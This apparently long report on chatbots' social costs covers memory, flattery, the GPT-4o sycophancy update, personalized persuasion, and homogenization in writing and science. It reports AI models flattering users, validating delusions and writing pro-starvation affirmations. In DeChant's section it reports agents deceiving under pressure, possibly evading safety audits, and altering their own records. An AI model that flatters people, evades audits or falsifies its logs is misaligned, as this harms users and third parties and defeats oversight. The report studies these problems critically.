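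Flattery can also hurt people other than the user, such as the other person in a quarrel. In an extreme case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. Lawsuits allege that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026, a federal judge allowed his estate's suit to continue alongside a separate one for his mother's estate. According to Legal Newsline, the judge reasoned that encouraging harm to others is not necessarily the same issue as encouraging self-harm. The reported allegations concern what ChatGPT told Soelberg rather than its memory, but the judge's distinction would apply equally to harm that memory had made worse.

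### Personalized persuasion

A chatbot that knows a lot about someone might also be better at changing their mind, perhaps for an advertiser or a political party. The most dramatic figure comes from University of Zurich researchers, who tested AI-written arguments on a Reddit debating forum in 2024. They used another model to infer people's age, politics and other traits from their posts, then tailored the arguments to them. Ireri reports their preliminary finding that the personalized messages were up to six times as persuasive as human-written ones.

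This figure can't show the effect of personalization, because the human messages differed from the AI ones in many other ways. The relevant comparison is with the same model without the personal information. The Reddit users also hadn't known they were in an experiment, and after a backlash the researchers decided not to publish the study, so it didn't go through the usual scrutiny.

Two other experiments that Ireri describes give better support. In a randomized trial of debates, people were more likely to end up agreeing with a model that had personal information about them. In the other, messages that ChatGPT tailored, partly to personality traits, had more influence than untailored ones.

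Much larger trials found that personalization had only a small effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports trials in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. Personalization added less than one percentage point to the change in people's attitudes. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and the choice of instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent.

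These trials deserve more weight than the Reddit figure because they isolated the effect of personalization and had enough participants to measure a small effect. They don't show how much a chatbot could influence someone who had confided in it for several years, because their models had limited information about a stranger and only one conversation in which to use it. Ireri expects much more detailed personalization to increase the influence, which is possible but untested. Even a small effect could matter if one company's chatbot had it on millions of voters before a close election, and people who had never used the chatbot would then live with the result.

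### What companies remember and customers forget

*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) describes a more general imbalance. When two people know each other for years, both forget most of what was said, which makes it easier to forgive and to change. A company with an AI system can keep nearly all of what is said. Dorri and Zwick define memory power asymmetry as the imbalance that arises when one side is far better able to record, retain, retrieve and integrate the history of a relationship, and can use that history selectively.

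In Dorri and Zwick's example, a customer disputes the refusal of a loan, and the company cites old conversations of which the customer has no comparable record. The company can find the sentence that helps its case and leave out the rest. This differs from a seller knowing about a hidden defect, because both sides were present at the conversations. Dorri and Zwick argue that the imbalance matters even if the company never abuses it, because people who expect a permanent record may censor themselves. They also expect customers to come to depend on the company for an account of their own past.

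The theory makes testable predictions, for instance that the effects will be stronger in long, high-stakes relationships and weaker where customers can see and delete what the company holds. But Dorri and Zwick offer no data. Banks and insurers kept detailed files on their customers long before chatbots, so researchers first need to find out how much AI memory adds. Chatbots may narrow the gap in one respect, since a user who can search their old chats has a better record of them than of most conversations with a bank clerk.

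Proposed remedies include systems that forget by design and equal access to records, but these can conflict. A customer who deletes an embarrassing conversation is less likely to have it quoted back, but can't use it to contest the company's version of events. If the company keeps its own copy, deletion worsens the imbalance in access to records.

### Agents that remember what they did

DeChant argues that memory will make AI agents harder to understand and control. He is concerned with episodic memory, an agent's memory of events it took part in, rather than its memory of facts such as a user's diet. People seem to build plans from past episodes, and he expects agents to do the same. In one of his examples, a household robot sees its owner go next door to borrow sugar. When the owner later wants cookies, the robot tries to fetch sugar the same way, without understanding that the owner had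 asked the neighbour's permission before going in.

DeChant also expects memory to help an agent deceive people, because a long deception requires it to keep track of what it did and what it reported. He cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to break the law in a simulation, was deceptive about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. The analogy to memory is loose, because a scratchpad gives a model room to reason before it acts, and that alone might explain the result. He also suggests that an agent could learn when safety audits happen and evade them, but this is conjecture.

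He doesn't want developers to do without memory, since a good record lets people monitor an agent that they can't watch and work out why it acted as it did. Instead, he proposes four principles:

- People should be able to interpret an agent's memories.
- Users should be able to add and delete memories.
- The format should let users detach memories from the rest of the system.
- The agent should not be able to edit its own memories.

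ChatGPT's memory meets DeChant's principles only partly. It is stored as text outside the model's weights, and people can read and remove it, but the summary that users see may omit details. ChatGPT also breaks the last principle, that an agent should not edit its own memories, whenever its background process rewrites a note about a coming trip as one about a past trip. DeChant proposes this principle because an agent whose reward depends on its own report might alter the record instead of doing the work. That is a good reason to protect a log of an agent's actions, but not to leave a user's travel plans out of date.

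DeChant acknowledges some tension between letting users change memories and keeping them intact. This tension is worse in the case of the household spy, because an owner with complete control over the robot's memories could delete the evidence.

### Testing a model without a past

Tests of sycophancy have usually given the model no history with the user. Results from Jain and colleagues suggest that such tests can mislead people choosing a model. Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sycophantic of the five models, but with memory profiles it was more sycophantic than three of the others. GPT 5.1, which was more sycophantic than Gemini without context, hardly changed when given memory profiles.

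Leaks are a different problem, because a test with one task per user would have put GPT-5's leak rate at 0.1 per cent and missed how leaks accumulated over the next 39 tasks. DeChant adds that nobody can know before release which memories an agent will form, because that depends on how people use it.

Developers can still do better by testing with invented memories than with none. When Pulipaka and colleagues moved their questions to the end of longer conversations, models failed about as often as they had in the short test. Invented memories are therefore an easy way to look for problems in longer conversations. This result doesn't show whether they predict behaviour after months of real use. Jain and colleagues studied only two weeks and expect the mirroring to grow with time, but they didn't test this.

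### Whose choice would have to change

Flattery and leaks of a user's own secrets are internalities if the user chose to have memory but gave too little weight to these risks. In that case, showing users which memories shaped an answer may help, as would an easy way to delete those memories. Someone who never changed the default setting hasn't weighed the risks, so for that person the default matters more than being shown which memories were used.

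If chatbot memory turns out to cause dependence, that would also be an internality, a harm users do to their future selves. Warnings during use would probably do little, because the convenience is immediate and the harm comes later. A limit that people set in advance, such as automatic deletion after three months, suits this problem better.

The stored note about the sister is an externality, and so is advice that harms the other side in a quarrel or persuasion that shifts an election. Better settings for users won't solve these problems, because the harm falls on people who don't control the settings. The sister can't bargain with her brother over a note she doesn't know about. Someone else has to act for her, either the developer, by not storing certain facts about third parties, or a lawmaker, by making it costly to store them.

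Memory power asymmetry can involve both internalities and externalities. A customer who loses a dispute because of old chats bears that loss personally, and it is an internality only if they underestimated it when they agreed to the record. If many people become afraid to speak freely, the loss to those who would have heard them is an externality. An agent that walks into the neighbour's flat also harms the neighbour, even if its owner carefully weighed the benefits of having it remember.

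## GPT-4o's flattering update: when approval guides training

Training, like memory, can make chatbots flatter users. Developers train them partly on what users like, and users often like hearing that they are right. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI then published two accounts of how its users' approval had led to a result it regretted.

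### What changed in the training

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company refines a model after its initial training. The model writes answers to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

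An example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose training scores each answer by adding its mark from the main signal to w times its user approval. A frank answer gets 8 from the main signal and 6 for approval, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 8. The frank answer scores higher as long as w is below 1. If w starts at 0.6 and each of three changes adds 0.15, the frank answer still scores higher after any one or two changes. All three raise w to 1.05, and the flattering answer then scores higher. In real training the tipping point would differ from prompt to prompt, so flattery would increase more gradually.

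OpenAI said the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites Bloomberg for a case in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

In its longer account, OpenAI acknowledged that memory can worsen flattery but said it had no evidence of a broad effect. The Decoder went further than OpenAI, reporting that memory had made the problem worse. The later experiments with memory profiles are better evidence than either statement.

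### Why OpenAI released it

Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's usual automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

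The company therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's unease. It went with the numbers, and later described this as "the wrong call". The AI newsletter Interconnects commented that odd models are common during development and that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with them, which makes the mistake easier to understand. A company that held back every model that felt slightly off might release very little.

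The A/B test had a more basic weakness, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had added to the training. If people reward flattery, training on their ratings will make the model more flattering, and they will then rate it highly in the test. Such a test can detect that users dislike a model, but it can't detect when they like one for a bad reason.

OpenAI's accounts don't mention competition, so they give no evidence that a rival pushed the company into the release. Competition could still make this kind of mistake harder to avoid. If people choose between chatbots the way they rate answers, a developer that trains a less flattering model will lose users to one that doesn't. This pressure depends on how much people prefer flattery, and on whether they would still prefer it if they saw its effects.

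### Flattery in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how flattery affects people who ask for advice about a conflict. Their preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, reported two experiments with 1,604 participants. The version published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405.

They first measured how often 11 models endorse what users have done. On 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues also used, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average, although the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The human rate for these posts is zero because the researchers selected only posts with that verdict. The paper's headline figure is that models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. This seems to mean percentage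 points, since the charts show each model's difference from the human rate. That rate was 39 per cent on general advice questions.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves as the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict they had been in and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table gives the estimated effect of flattering responses compared with critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

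| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the answer | Willingness to use it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

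In the live conversations, participants who talked to the flattering chatbot were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the conflict, a measure that combined apologizing, doing something to improve the situation and changing their own behaviour. They were also 13 per cent more willing to use the chatbot again. When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a flattering one.

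A warning label probably wouldn't help much. Participants trusted a reply less when the researchers told them it came from an AI system, but flattery affected their judgement of the conflict about as much as when they thought a person had written it.

None of the experiments included a neutral chatbot. The researchers compared a model that always took the user's side with one that always took the other side, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often read neutral replies as agreement, which is a fair reason for the choice but doesn't remove the problem. The problem matters most in the live conversations, because the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous disputes and nobody knew who had been at fault. Some people who felt less need to apologize may have had nothing to apologize for. The imagined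 disputes avoid this difficulty for anyone who accepts Reddit's verdict, but participants had no real relationship at stake in them.

The experiments also measured intentions straight after a single exchange, so they don't show how many friendships a flattering chatbot damages or how many customers a frank one loses. They do show that users can prefer an answer that leaves somebody else worse off, as when a user who was at fault gets a pleasant answer and doesn't apologize to the other person.

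### How users rate misleading conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar patterns in real use. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which gave them access to 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The team used a model to label the conversations for "disempowerment potential", so that people didn't have to read them. A conversation has this potential if it could give the user false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values.

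Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might, for example, confirm a delusion about a government plot, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would still be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up around 40 per cent of all use. Anthropic says AI's influence is helpful in the vast majority of cases when people turn to it for such personal matters.

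Besides potential harm, the researchers looked for actual harm. They found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it. These rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message a week later may never tell the chatbot. The labels are also approximate. The model's labels were within one level of a human rater's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels.

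Sharma and colleagues also examined how users rated such conversations, using a separate sample of more than 500,000 that had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of every kind got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which the user had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings fell well below average only where users had already acted against their values or accepted a judgement that wasn't really theirs. The drop is partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret.

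People seem to rate an answer lower once they have seen how it harmed them, but they usually rate it before then. If so, the harm is an internality, and thumbs-up data will record the benefit and miss most of the harm. The evidence isn't conclusive. Most users never rate anything, and those who do may be unusual. People may also be grateful for help with a personal crisis whether or not the advice is good, although the pattern held within each subject area. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker answer.

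Developers don't have to use these ratings directly in training. Many instead train a preference model, which predicts which answers people will favour, and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common. Anthropic's preference model therefore didn't strongly favour disempowering answers, the way one trained on raw ratings might have, but it did little to discourage them.

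### Bad publicity as a brake

The April episode is also evidence that developers can't flatter their users without limit, because too much flattery puts users off even in the short term. Users in the small test had liked the model, but within days of the full release people were complaining about it. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could tell from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

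OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to stop a release, even when the A/B tests looked good. There have been signs of improvement since then. In tests by Jain and colleagues, GPT 5.1 was much less sycophantic than the older GPT 4.1 Mini. But GPT 4.1 Mini is also smaller, so the difference may not come from anything OpenAI did about flattery.

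By contrast, among the Claude conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the rise came from changes in the models or in which users left ratings.

Bad publicity discourages only the flattery that people notice. The April update flattered users so obviously that they could laugh at it. Milder flattery is harder to recognize, and participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair". In the experiments' imagined disputes, the flattering replies came from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, five months older than the April update. Returning to an earlier version removed the obvious excess but didn't guarantee frank replies.

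OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is a good remedy for advice that users come to regret. A developer could ask people a month later whether the advice had helped, and train on those answers instead. This approach would do less for the other person in a quarrel, because a user who never apologized and still believes they were right may be satisfied a month later.

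### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), users objected so strongly that the company restored it for paying subscribers. Some had grown attached to the model, which had a reputation for people-pleasing.

The protesting users were defending a different version of GPT-4o from the flattering April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier. They also had reasons other than wanting flattery. OpenAI (2026) said that some Plus and Pro subscribers had asked for more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. Users will complain if any popular product disappears suddenly. Still, paying customers protested and OpenAI gave way, so a developer planning to make a well-liked model less agreeable has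 reason to expect resistance.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though other companies could still build products on it. By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1 per cent of users chose it on a given day. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out that only paying subscribers could select a model, so that figure understates its popularity among those who had the choice. If one user in twenty could choose, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who could. Even then, the great majority had moved on within six months, which suggests that a company can lose little business by taking away a flattering model once people have had time to get used to another. OpenAI couldn't have been sure in August, when the complaints were coming in, that it would have so little to lose by February.

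## Studies that measured both the user's gain and the group's loss

Cheng and colleagues measured how much people liked flattering advice about a quarrel, but they didn't ask the other person in the quarrel whether the advice had harmed them. Researchers studying social media, story writing and science have measured both what individuals gain from a technology and what happens to the group. The social media research found that many people would be happier if nobody used the product. In story writing and science, researchers have mostly measured a loss of variety, and it is much harder to tell whether that leaves anyone worse off.

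### Paying for everyone to leave

Someone who dislikes TikTok may still use it because all their friends do. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) investigated how common this is among more than 1,000 American college students. Their later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), defines a product market trap as a product that people feel pressure to use because others use it, even though they would prefer it not to exist.

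The researchers first asked how much money students would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else carried on as usual. They told students that they would pick a sum at random and offer it only to those whose answers suggested they would accept it. A student who exaggerated could therefore miss an offer worth taking.

They then asked the same question, but told students that the other participants at their university would also get an offer to leave and that some would presumably take it. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or would need to be paid, for all the participants at their university to leave together.

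| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users needed if some others might leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Average amount when the sample includes non-users | $43 | $9 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
| Share of non-users who would pay for everyone to leave | 83% | 56% |

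The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit TikTok alone but would have paid $24 for everyone on campus to quit. These answers are consistent because the first compares using TikTok with being left out of it, while the second compares using it with a campus where nobody uses it. Taken at face value, they imply that being left out is $79 (55 + 24) worse than having no TikTok on campus. For Instagram, the difference is $53.

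Ordinary estimates of consumer benefit miss this difference because they measure only what a person would lose by giving up a product while others keep using it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American chatbot users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a random sum between $1 and $500. In March 2026, users needed an estimated $124.50 on average, although half would have accepted about $11. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and 12 months gives a benefit of $172 billion a year.

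That is a reasonable estimate of what individuals would lose by giving up chatbots on their own. But in the earlier example of a million users who each gain 10 from a feature and all end up at −5, the same method would measure a benefit of 10 per person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure leaves out externalities, which could be positive or negative. The figure may also be too low because 12 per cent of respondents refused even $500.

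The social media result is much stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, where the average user would have paid only $6 and most users would have paid nothing. Even for TikTok, it is unclear how many users are in a trap, because 60 per cent would have paid for everyone to leave for four weeks but only 33 per cent said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Some may have wanted a month's break without wanting TikTok to disappear. Students also live among their friends, so being left out may hurt them more than it would most adults. Some of the researchers also have a commercial interest in the subject, because they founded a company that helps groups take breaks from social media together.

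Still, the students did not object to phone apps in general. Only 5 per cent wanted a world without Maps, an app with no social component that the researchers included for comparison. Among Instagram users who wished it didn't exist, 76 per cent said they used it for fear of missing out.

When people use a product because others do, even a legal ban may not get them to stop. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) reports what teenagers said after Australia banned social media accounts for under-16s: they would want two in three of their peers to comply before they did. According to a Becker Friedman Institute brief, *Why Bans Fail* (2026), only about one in four 14- and 15-year-olds had complied. Two months later, compliance had fallen to about 5 per cent. As in the stag hunt, too few people expected the others to comply.

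### Parents who buy AI and would ban it

No published study appears to have asked chatbot users what they would pay for everyone to give up chatbots. The closest is *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments with about 2,000 parents of teenagers. Each parent said how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, to help with their child's education in four cases, where 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of other teenagers in their state used AI. The average answer rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in use, or about $11 from the lowest case to the highest, an increase of more than 60 per cent.

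In the main experiment, the researchers also warned about half of the parents that AI might harm learning, citing a trial in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT later scored nearly 20 per cent lower on a quantitative reasoning test taken without it. Parents who read this warning became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on children's skills, but they offered about as much for the subscription as the other parents. Fifty-seven per cent of them said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44 per cent of the other parents.

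A follow-up experiment tested whether parents had offered more in the high-use cases because they took popularity as a sign of quality. The researchers told some parents that 80 per cent of teenagers used AI and others that 40 per cent did. The two groups' opinions of the product didn't differ significantly. When the researchers asked parents why they supported a ban but let their own child use AI, the most common kind of answer, from about 20 per cent, was that the child might otherwise fall behind.

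This looks like the prisoner's dilemma, but the evidence is weaker than the evidence on TikTok. Parents answered yes or no to a question about a ban, with no money at stake, so their answers don't show how much they would give up to get one. The published version, *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, describes how competition can spread a technology "even if most adopters would prefer a collective ban". But in the main experiment, a majority of parents wanted a ban only after reading the warning. About half of the people who started the survey failed a question about how the bidding worked and couldn't continue, so the remaining parents may not be typical.

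In the first experiment, the researchers reminded every parent of AI's short-term benefits. When they left out this reminder in a second experiment, the warning reduced demand somewhat more, though the effect was still small.

### Better stories that are more alike

The best-known experiment on AI and variety, published by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in 2024, used AI that is now several generations old. It compared stories by people who had access to AI-generated plot ideas with stories by people who did not. According to *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), the stories written with AI ideas were rated more creative but were more similar to one another. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) adds that the least creative writers gained the most, and that writers stayed close to the model's suggestions. People who would have started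 from very different ideas therefore started from similar ones.

Other experiments from around the same time found a similar loss of variety. *One Tool, One Taste?* describes one in which people using ChatGPT came up with less distinct ideas than people using a different creativity tool. In another, help from a model trained to follow instructions made people's writing less diverse. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies in which human essays added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. But GPT-4 wrote its essays without human help, so the figure doesn't show what happens when people write with AI's help.

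The same pattern appears in chess, where it is less obviously a problem. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes an analysis of 52,000 players who used AI tools to study their games. They played better, but their opening moves became less varied. This loss of variety may reflect learning if the players dropped weaker openings.

Not every experiment has found an individual gain in originality. *One Tool, One Taste?* describes a crowdsourcing contest in which people working alone proposed more novel solutions than people working with AI, although the AI-assisted solutions scored higher on feasibility and value. Results also vary a great deal between studies, and *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that more than 80 per cent of this variation reflected real differences rather than chance. It reports reduced variety "in some settings", and found that the model people used was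 the only factor that consistently explained higher creativity.

A loss of variety matters more to people who need the best idea than to people who need a typical one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten writers' own story ideas would score 1 through 10, and that a chatbot offers all of them the same idea, which scores 7. If they all use it, the average rises from 5.5 to 7, but the best score falls from 10 to 7. Someone who reads one story at random is better off on average, while a publisher looking for a single outstanding story is worse off.

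If people use the chatbot's idea only when it is better than their own, the average rises to 7.6 and the best idea still scores 10. The ideas have four different scores instead of ten, but the publisher has lost nothing. The publisher loses only if people with excellent ideas abandon them, perhaps because they can't tell how good those ideas are. Anchoring makes this more likely, since people may see the chatbot's suggestion before they have thought of their own. Stories became more alike in the experiments, but a publisher can't tell from this whether the best ones disappeared.

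### Scientists who use AI

A loss of variety could be more serious in research, where it can take years to find out which ideas are good. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, looked for such a loss in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025, covering biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. On average, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an expected 7.33 years to lead a research project, 1.37 years less than others. But papers that used AI covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics than those that didn't.

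To find these papers, the researchers trained BERT, an older language model, to recognize AI research from titles and abstracts. They used papers from eight well-known AI journals and conferences as positive examples and a random sample of other papers in the six sciences as negative ones. They then used the trained model to find more journals and conferences that specialized in AI, and trained it again on papers from these.

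The researchers checked the model against labels from experts, with three experts labelling each of 1,320 papers. The model got an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1, which combines the share of flagged papers that really use AI with the share of AI papers that the model finds. The experts almost always agreed, so most of the errors were probably the model's.

It flagged only 0.75 per cent of all papers. A chemist who used ChatGPT to polish the wording of a paper would usually count as a non-user, because the abstract wouldn't mention it. Many of the flagged papers used older techniques such as support vector machines, which sort data into categories, or neural networks for recognizing images. The results are mostly about machine learning as a research method and only slightly about chatbots. Hao and colleagues found similar patterns in papers published since 2023, but they call that analysis preliminary.

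### How much of the career gain is selection?

Scientists who use AI may have been more successful to begin with, perhaps because they work in richer laboratories or in fields where papers get more citations. The researchers' definition of AI users could also exaggerate the benefit. Their career analysis counted scientists as AI users once they had published one paper that used AI, and people who write many papers are more likely to have written one.

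This effect can be large. Suppose that half of all scientists write 3 papers in their careers and half write 30, and that every paper has the same 1 per cent chance of using AI. Scientists with at least one AI paper will have written about 27 papers on average, and the others about 15. The AI users look almost twice as productive, even though AI did not increase anyone's output.

Hao and colleagues tried to control for selection by comparing scientists in similar positions early in their careers. The advantage remained, so they concluded that AI itself contributes to it. But this comparison can't account for differences that arise later, such as a large grant that pays for both AI and more papers, and they acknowledge that they couldn't fully establish cause and effect. AI probably helps scientists' careers, but by less than these figures suggest.

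### Is science getting narrower?

To measure the range of topics, the researchers used another language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a field, found the average position c of their points p, and measured the distance from c to the farthest paper:

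KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

They call this distance the knowledge extent (KE). They then did the same with 1,000 papers that didn't use AI, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The median distance was 4.63 per cent shorter for AI papers.

Because the formula uses only the farthest paper, one very unusual paper can change the result. But AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, based on how evenly papers were spread across topics. AI papers covered a narrower range in all six sciences and in more than 70 per cent of their subfields.

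These results compare AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. Science as a whole narrows only if AI papers replace more varied ones instead of adding to them. That could well happen, since AI papers get more citations and tend to concentrate on topics with plenty of data, but the 4.63 per cent figure doesn't measure it.

Papers that share any other method might be just as concentrated. Electron microscopes, for instance, are useful for only some questions, so papers that rely on them probably cover a narrower range than a random sample. Repeating the analysis with a few established methods would show whether AI is unusual.

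Hao and colleagues also found less contact between scientists who follow up on AI research, measured by how often papers that cite the same earlier paper also cite one another. As a share of the number possible, these citations were 22 per cent lower when the earlier paper used AI. The researchers suggest that people are crowding around popular results without building on one another's work. But they also found that papers citing an AI paper covered a range of topics 3.46 per cent wider than those citing a non-AI paper, so some may not have cited one another because their topics differed.

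### Lost welfare and lost variety

Only the social media researchers asked people what the group's situation was worth to them, so only they could compare the user's gain and the group's loss in the same units. For TikTok, the answers show a loss of welfare among the students, including those who never used it. The gains and losses measured in the studies of stories and papers can't be compared in this way. Nobody knows how many extra citations would make up for a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics, or whether the narrower range does any harm. Hao and colleagues point out that more people working on the same questions could make results more reliable and lead to practical solutions sooner.

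A loss of variety in science could still be very harmful. If ten laboratories all try the most promising approach and it fails, none of them has an alternative under way. *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (2025) argues that widespread reliance on the same models could hold back innovation in this way. The claim is plausible, but the paper does not measure it. Testing it would require following fields for long enough to see whether those that adopted AI early made fewer important discoveries.

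The individual gains in science should also be adjusted downward, because some of the benefits of citations and leadership positions come from being ahead of other scientists. If everyone adopts AI, they can't all get ahead, just as Pigou's two rivals gained nothing when they both advertised. The same is true of parents who buy AI to keep their child from falling behind. The story ratings don't need this adjustment, because a better story is still better when everyone else's has improved too.

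The number of junior scientists may fall as well. The average AI paper had 1.99 junior authors, compared with 2.89 for papers that didn't use AI. The difference in established authors was much smaller, 3.58 compared with 4.01. If AI is replacing junior researchers, those who adopt it may advance sooner partly because others never get a place on a team. A comparison of published scientists' careers wouldn't include the people who missed out.

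Newer models could reduce some of these problems. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* proposes giving the AI a variety of personas so that different people get different suggestions. Chatbot memory might have a similar effect unintentionally, because people with different histories would get different answers, but this is conjecture. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier experiments covered only a few combinations of models, tasks and users. Those experiments show that AI can reduce variety, but not that it has to.

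In education, a different kind of product may avoid the conflict. According to Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, AI tutors that guided students through problems instead of giving them the answers did little or no harm to later learning. Parents who bought such a tutor to help their child keep up would have less reason to want it banned. A more capable model that just gave better answers could make the conflict worse, because refusing to use it would put a child further behind.

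For science, Hao and colleagues recommend AI systems that help researchers gather new kinds of data as well as analyse existing data. That would address the likely cause of the concentration, since AI research clustered where data was plentiful. How topical or well funded a subject was had almost no relation to where scientists used AI.

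## Personal advice and the stock of shared knowledge

AI may narrow the range of topics that scientists study, and it may also reduce what other people add to shared knowledge. People who work out their own problems often learn something that would help others, and may tell a friend or post it online. If a chatbot solves the problem for them, they have less to pass on. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, built a mathematical model of this process. In its worst case, everyone gets excellent personal advice while the general knowledge they need to use it disappears. The model is purely theoretical, and evidence from websites where people share knowledge supports only parts of it.

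### Learning for oneself and for others

An investor needs general knowledge, such as how shares differ from bonds, and knowledge of their own situation, such as when they will need the money. Someone who reads about investing gains both, mainly to make their own decision, but the general knowledge can spread to other people. The example in the paper, which the MIT Stone Center published, is a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug. The fix mostly benefits the engineer, who would mostly be helping strangers by explaining it publicly.

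General knowledge of this kind is a public good, and AI advice about a person's own case weakens people's incentive to produce it. Chatbot memory presumably strengthens this effect by making the advice more personal.

Acemoglu and colleagues measure knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. With a precision of 4, for example, the typical error is half a unit. A person's precision about their own case is

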